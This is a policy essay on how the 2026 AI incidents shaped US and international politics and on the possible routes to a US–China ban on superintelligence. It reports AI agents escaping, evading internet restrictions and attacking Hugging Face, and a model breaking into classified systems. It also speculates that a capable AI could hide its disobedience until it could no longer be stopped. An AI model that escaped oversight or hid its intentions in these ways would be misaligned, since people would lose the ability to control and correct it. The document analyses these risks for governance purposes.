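On 23 July, Rep. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with other officials, order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to Lieu's office (2026). Within days of OpenAI's admission, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits. On 31 July, Public Citizen demanded an investigation and called the incident a "historic inflection point" in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

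After Coxon resigned, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune worked on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People close to the talks said on 10 September that Coxon's warning was largely the reason, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 14 September, the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

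*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill, after less than three weeks of momentum. That fits Birkland's account of windows for policy change that soon close, though the approaching election would have slowed most bills.

AI companies reacted more quickly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause nearly all work that let its most capable models use tools. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model.

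These pauses probably wouldn't have happened without the incidents, but the companies decided when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing Astra, its most capable model yet, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

It is harder to tell whether public opinion changed, because few polls asked the same question before and after July. In September 2026, 48% wanted a pause, a smaller share than in two 2025 polls that used different wording. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment did rise, from around half in 2025 to about two-thirds, according to Common Dreams, but escaped agents are unlikely to explain that increase.

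### What the incidents caused

Many of these developments had started before the incidents. The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Development | What was already under way | Likely effect of the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Other AI safety bills | More attention, and perhaps an earlier introduction |
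| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause | Nothing comparable at OpenAI | Main cause |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban | Casar already wanted slower development | Probably hastened it |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his ban | ControlAI had written the text | Coxon's can't be a cause; July's may have helped |
| 10 September | News of the Senate bill | Years of discussion about AI safety | Coxon's warning a major cause |
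| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing | Anthropic had already called for a verifiable way to slow down | Made other companies readier to agree |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May | Perhaps encouraged the channel |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord | Voluntary testing since June | Probably hastened it |

Accounts differ on the order of events. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) places the Kill Switch Act just before the Hugging Face breach, but DW and Lieu's office say it was introduced after OpenAI's admission. DW and Lieu's office are probably right, although the sponsors must have started drafting the bill earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists another frontier AI bill, from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte.

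Miotti presents the letter from more than 70 British parliamentarians, which came three days after Coxon's warning, as proof of how quickly politics can move. Some may well have signed because of the warning. But Miotti's organisation was ready to use the opportunity because it had already written the bill the signatories were supporting and had spent months recruiting parliamentarians.

The incidents most clearly affected relations between American companies. Coxon said the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between them more feasible, though he didn't think they were on course to prevent a global race (quoted in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*).

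The cause of the July attack was fairly clear, but people disagreed about the remedy. Lieu wanted an emergency shutdown power, and others wanted audits or a ban. An opinion article in Common Dreams argued for limiting what agents may do as well as how intelligent they can be. A more cynical article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI turned a real crisis to its advantage, because warnings about AI's power also advertise it. Nobody had died, and the president was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Kingdon's theory wouldn't predict a ban under those conditions.

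Five months is also a short time. Birkland looked for an event's effects over the following two years, which here would run until July 2028. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. One bill's sponsor is adding audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. In November, Cruz hoped the next Congress would find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

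Still, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found on 4 December that there was no clear consensus in Congress. It also describes Irreplaceable, a new group running a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. If another shock comes, organised groups and draft laws will be better prepared than in July.

### How Mythos strengthened national control

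A frightening AI system can also convince a government that it needs to control the technology itself. Miotti wrote in *Persuasion* that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti campaigns for a ban and doesn't explain how the break-in happened, but the administration clearly took Mythos seriously. It set up voluntary testing in June. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in September.

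Testing lets officials learn about a powerful model early, and export controls keep it from foreigners. Neither limits how powerful the next model can be. Rival governments that hear what Mythos can do will want a similar model.

The game described earlier shows how an alarming accident can make a race more likely. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and values being the only state with superintelligence at 100. Racing against a state that has stopped is then worth 45. If an accident raises the government's estimate of the risk to 12% and changes nothing else, racing is worth −32, so it would rather stop too. But if the accident also convinces the government that winning is worth 200, racing is worth 56, which is more than before the accident even though its estimate of the risk has more than doubled.

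A government might also take over the AI companies. Private companies ran airport security screening in the United States until the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ten weeks later Congress made it a federal responsibility. Nationalizing AI was already being discussed before the 2026 incidents. Reason (2025) reported that Hawley's bill would have officials recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A president might need a law authorizing a takeover, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

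A government takeover of AI companies could make a ban easier to enforce, because the government could order the work to stop without resistance from shareholders. However, officials who had just taken over the companies for national security would probably want to use them. They would also make the work more secret, so it would be harder for a rival to verify that the work had stopped.

### Which accident would favour a ban?

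Based on the evidence above, the table gives the most likely response to each shock. Deaths would make governments more likely to respond strongly, but the direction of their response would depend at least as much on who was to blame.

| Shock | Severity | Cause | Origin | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More break-ins by escaped agents | Low | Clear | United States | Testing, reporting rules and short company pauses |
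| A long power failure in which AI may have played a part | High | Disputed | Unknown | Inquiries, then slow and partial rules |
| A developer loses control of a system and thousands of Americans die | Very high | Clear | United States | A domestic pause or a state takeover; a ban if China is alarmed too |
| The same disaster | Very high | Clear | China | Retaliation, tighter chip controls and probably a faster race |
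| Terrorists use a model to make a weapon | Very high | Clear | Any country | State control over access, and limits on publishing weights |
| Both countries lose control of similar systems | Very high | Clear | Both | A ban, or at least a joint pause |
| A model gives one country a sudden military advantage | No accident | Clear | Either | A race, with more state control |

A disaster in only one country might not change the other government's position. If an American system killed thousands of Americans, Chinese leaders could conclude that American companies were careless and that their own were safer. They might even see an American pause as a chance to catch up. As in the game, the less worried state can keep both racing, so an accident has to frighten both governments to stop the race. A system that escaped from one country and did serious damage in the other might frighten both, but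 only if the victim believed that it was an accident. The new incident channel could help convince the victim of that.

A recent scandal involving suspected Chinese espionage suggests how Americans might react to a shock they blamed on China. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal, which broke in November, added to support in both parties for putting tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Several proposals already existed, and House leaders from both parties backed the idea. Although the scandal wasn't an AI accident, it fitted Kingdon's theory better than the Hugging Face attack did, because many politicians already agreed on the remedy.

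Governments might also hide an accident. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and a government that lost control of a secret military AI would have similar reasons to lie. If it did, the public would learn nothing, and a rival government might see only signs that the project was further ahead than it had thought.

### The first large accident may come too late

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A system clever enough to take control might avoid giving itself away through small acts of disobedience until people could no longer stop it. In that case, humanity would not recover from the first major accident.

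Weaker systems come before superintelligence, and they may fail visibly while they can still be stopped, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. With many developers running many copies of their models, such failures have more chances to occur. But developers also learn from each failure. If they train a model to stop misbehaving in tests without changing its goals, they could remove the warning signs while the model remains dangerous.

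Even a clear warning would be useless if governments took too long to respond. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year of an accident bad enough to make both powers want a ban. The table shows the chance that such an accident happens early enough for them to reach an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. The numbers are illustrative.

| Years until superintelligence | If an agreement takes two years | If it takes one year |
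|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 51% |
| 5 | 66% | 76% |

Preparation matters most when time is short, but the two powers have held no talks on a superintelligence ban comparable to the years of argument that preceded the nuclear test ban. Starting talks early wouldn't guarantee that a warning came in time, or that governments would draw the right lesson from it.

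## By what routes could a ban come about, and how likely are they?

A ban could come about most quickly after a shock, but it could also begin with an American law, modest safety talks, or smaller countries acting first. The table lists the steps by which each route would bring the United States and China under the same limit.

| Route | Steps in order | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after a shock | An accident alarms both governments; one proposes a joint halt and the other accepts; inspectors find the chips; both countries make the halt law | Alarming both governments at once |
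| American ban first | Congress passes a ban and a president signs it; Washington offers China rewards or threatens penalties; China accepts the same limit | China's consent |
| Growth from safety talks | Incident reports; shared testing; common standards; a limit on what anyone may build | Moving from standards to a limit |
| Coalition first | Other states ban superintelligence at home and train inspectors; the United States and China join | Getting the two leaders to join |

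### A halt after a shock

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed version of this route in July 2026, calling it Plan A. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work. In its scenario, several scares like the one over Mythos convince the US government that it is losing control. AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint scheme to China. China accepts because it is worried too, and because it is behind and would rather have an enforced tie than lose. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

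Plan A is a conditional ban rather than a permanent one. Both countries would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and allow superintelligence around 2040 if they had learned to make it safe.

The group thinks it could trace 98.5% of existing chips. This may be optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected around 5% to remain unaccounted for. Even 1.5% of the world's frontier chips would be about 300,000. If one government held them all and they matched H100s, that government could perform 10²⁷ operations in under three months. The group calculates that a secret project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but a breakthrough in algorithms could shorten that time.

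The story is written so that Americans make only good decisions. Real American and Chinese leaders would probably need a shock to agree to a ban. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did happen by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

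Such an event might not prompt much of a policy response. In October 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance of an insufficient response at 78%, even if AI killed more than a million people. Foreign-policy experts are more hopeful. In Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), more than 70% expected a serious accident to make AI governance more coherent. But governments could coordinate their rules much better without banning superintelligence.

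### An American ban, then pressure abroad

This route looked easier in 2023. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, based on a workshop that year, describes a scenario in which the United States promotes a treaty against training runs above 10²⁸ operations and China resists at first. In that scenario, export controls have left China at least five years behind, and only three American-led partnerships and the US government can build the next generation of models. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that China was actually about six months behind.

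If the United States banned superintelligence first, it would give China the concession it most wants before negotiations began. In the game described earlier, a state had good reason to keep racing after its rival stopped if the risk was 5%. Congress could keep some leverage by passing a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching one. But a ban already in force would cost American companies so much that Beijing could hardly dismiss it as a trick to keep China behind.

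### Growing a limit out of safety talks

The United States and China have already taken the first step by setting up their dialogue and incident channel. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that they start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. China could contribute, because the Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Governments that trusted each other's tests could eventually agree on which results were unacceptable.

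A permanent standards body could also tighten its rules quickly after an accident. Trager notes that the Financial Action Task Force adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The hardest part is moving from testing models to forbidding them. Testing rules don't threaten a company's business, because it can often fix a model that fails and release it later, but a limit on capability does. The talks have also produced very little in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen isn't in any of the written statements released afterwards. If they won't put that in writing, a written limit on superintelligence is probably a long way off.

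### Starting without the two leaders

Hunt, who wants Britain to lead, argues that it regulated in vitro fertilisation (IVF) early, in the 1990s. This precedent is weak because the first IVF baby was born in Britain more than a decade earlier, in 1978. Hunt also points to a useful promise by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

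A coalition could write conditional promises like this into a treaty that took effect once both leading powers had signed, so no country would have to stop alone. If the two powers ignored it at first, as the nuclear states have ignored the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, the text would be ready when a shock made them want a treaty.

### What forecasters say

There is no good forecast of a ban on superintelligence. The closest is Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. It resolves yes only if there is a binding, enforced halt to development above some threshold, but the halt could be temporary. A US-led coalition could also meet the conditions without China's consent if it threatened countries that refused to stop with sanctions and something stronger, such as cyberattacks.

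The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about weaker agreements. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to become parties, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* only requires them to sign. The other markets in the table come from Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* and *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*, and from Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

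| Question | Source and date | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to any AI regulation treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | Metaculus, July 2025 | Not given | 19% by 2030; 30% by 2035; 40% by 2040 |
| The same | Metaculus, October 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030; 25% by 2035 |
| Such a treaty signed by the US and China | Metaculus, January 2025 | 19 | 35% before 2030; 59% before 2035; 71% before 2040 |
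| The same | Metaculus, October 2025 | 26 | 26% before 2030; 40% before 2035; 50% before 2040 |
| Agreement signed by at least the US and China, "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks" | Manifold, March 2026 | About 10 | 6% before 2027 |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development | Manifold, March 2026 | About 9 | 23% by the end of 2033 |
| Developing "certain forms of AI" becomes illegal throughout the US, through a ban aimed at general capabilities | Manifold, April 2025 | 97 | 20% by the end of 2037 |
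| xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI training or development for safety reasons | Solflare, June 2026 | Not given | 13% before 2027 |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | 25% by 2028; 50% by 2030; 75% by 2034 |

The forecasts aren't very consistent. Metaculus forecasters gave an AI treaty by 2035 about the same probability as Manifold traders gave an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033, even though a treaty that only monitored AI would count on Metaculus. A moratorium ought to be much less likely, even if one imposed without China would count. Manifold's 23% came from nine traders, so it shows little more than that a few interested people didn't think the idea absurd.

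Both Metaculus forecasts fell during 2025, but they predate the attack on Hugging Face and everything that followed it. The situation can change quickly. The market on company pauses stood at 13% in June, and OpenAI announced a training pause in August. One such surprise doesn't discredit the market, since events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight.

Brandt and Segal's survey for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be poorly coordinated in 2035. A US–China deal was their most common choice of catalyst for a binding agreement among many countries, but CFR calls such a deal "a dim prospect". The respondents were mostly based in North America, and the survey asked about AI governance in general rather than a ban.

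### Multiplying the steps

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who first thought that "too many low probability things" had to go right for Plan A to work, but later decided that it was a good plan for a very hard problem. Simple arithmetic supports his first reaction, because a plan that needs several unlikely things to happen is no more likely to succeed than the least likely of them.

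Suppose a ban needs five things: Washington wants one, Beijing wants one, they agree on inspections, both make the ban law, and both keep to it. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a shock raises each chance to 80%, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 15% chance of such a shock, and 50% for each step otherwise, the overall chance is about 8%. These percentages are invented, and most accidents that killed 50 people would probably raise the chances by less than this.

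But the steps aren't independent. A government frightened enough to sign a ban is also more likely to accept inspectors and obey the rules. Suppose there is an even chance that both governments come to take the danger seriously. If they do, each step has an 80% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all five is now about 16%, compared with about 3% if the steps were independent.

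Dependence between steps can also make a ban less likely. An accident that persuaded the United States to stop might persuade China that it could overtake. The estimate also depends partly on how the forecaster chooses the steps. Dividing the process into ten steps and giving each a 50% chance produces an estimate of about 0.1%, and leaving out the difficult steps produces a higher one. The chances of the four routes can't be added together, because every route needs the same two governments to agree.

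### What optimists and sceptics expect of leaders

Optimists think understanding the danger would change what governments want. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any country that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, "out of fear for their own lives". It notes that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. thezvi writes that Washington's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Industry leaders are also becoming blunter. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people, according to VOA.

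Sceptics doubt that leaders will believe this, or that believing it would be enough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. Another critic, Kyle Corbitt, called the politics naive and couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, which is part of the plan. Others told thezvi that the plan underestimates American hostility to China. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, praises Plan A but also says it "isn't likely to happen".

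If Lee's side of the chasm includes the next American president, even a sound argument for a treaty won't produce one.

### Is there enough time?

The dates below are rough judgements, based on the American political calendar and on how long earlier negotiations took.

| Route | When both powers might be bound |
|---|---|
| Halt after a shock | Within a year of the shock if a text and monitoring equipment are ready; otherwise two or three years |
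| American ban first | The early 2030s, if a president willing to sign takes office in January 2029 |
| Growth from safety talks | The early to mid-2030s |
| Coalition first | A coalition treaty by about 2029; no clear date for the two leaders |

If the faster forecasts are right, there is little time for any of these routes. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. The AI Futures Project's default scenario reaches superintelligence in 2030. In October 2025, 627 forecasters on Metaculus expected that by April 2028 AIs would write programs that could program AIs, and 332 expected about 32 months to pass between an early form of AGI and superintelligence.

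If these forecasts are right, only a shock is likely to bring about a ban quickly enough, and only if governments have prepared. A president who took office in 2029 could be negotiating after AI had begun to do most AI research.

If the slower forecasts are right, there is time for every route to a ban. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) at 2047, if it arrives this century. However, AI could automate its own research before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours.

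Slower AI progress would give governments more time to agree on a ban, but they would have to maintain it for longer. A ban signed in 2032 would have to last 18 years to reach 2050, and Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements tend to fall apart. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, though American and Russian limits on long-range missiles lasted a few decades. Computing would also become cheaper over that time, making it easier to cheat.

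### Would half a ban help?

Governments are much more likely to adopt something short of a ban. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compares strategies by how much time they would give researchers to make AI safe. Strong international cooperation might give them ten years, and the US government acting alone might give them one to three. A leading company that used up its lead would gain two to nine months. Even the shorter periods could matter if making AI safe turned out to be fairly easy.

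Greenblatt also thinks that weaker versions of Plan A could develop into better ones, and that verification and openness alone would provide much of the benefit. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, but he thinks trying such a partial agreement might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut down development completely.

Some partial measures would do more than others to prepare for a ban. A shared register of chips, or a duty to report large training runs, would give inspectors information they would need to enforce one. Restrictions on releasing models would help much less, although experts gave them an even chance of being adopted by 2030. A company could still train a restricted model and use it internally to design the next one. Such restrictions could also reduce the pressure for a ban, as voluntary promises sometimes do.

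A limit on both powers' largest training runs would be the most valuable partial outcome, even if they set it far above the one in the MIRI draft and let it expire after three years. It would require both governments to admit that some AI systems are too dangerous to build for now, and to check each other's data centres. After three years, they could extend the limit with inspectors and working equipment already in place. They could also let it lapse, in which case developers would have three years of improvements in chips and algorithms to help them make up the lost time.
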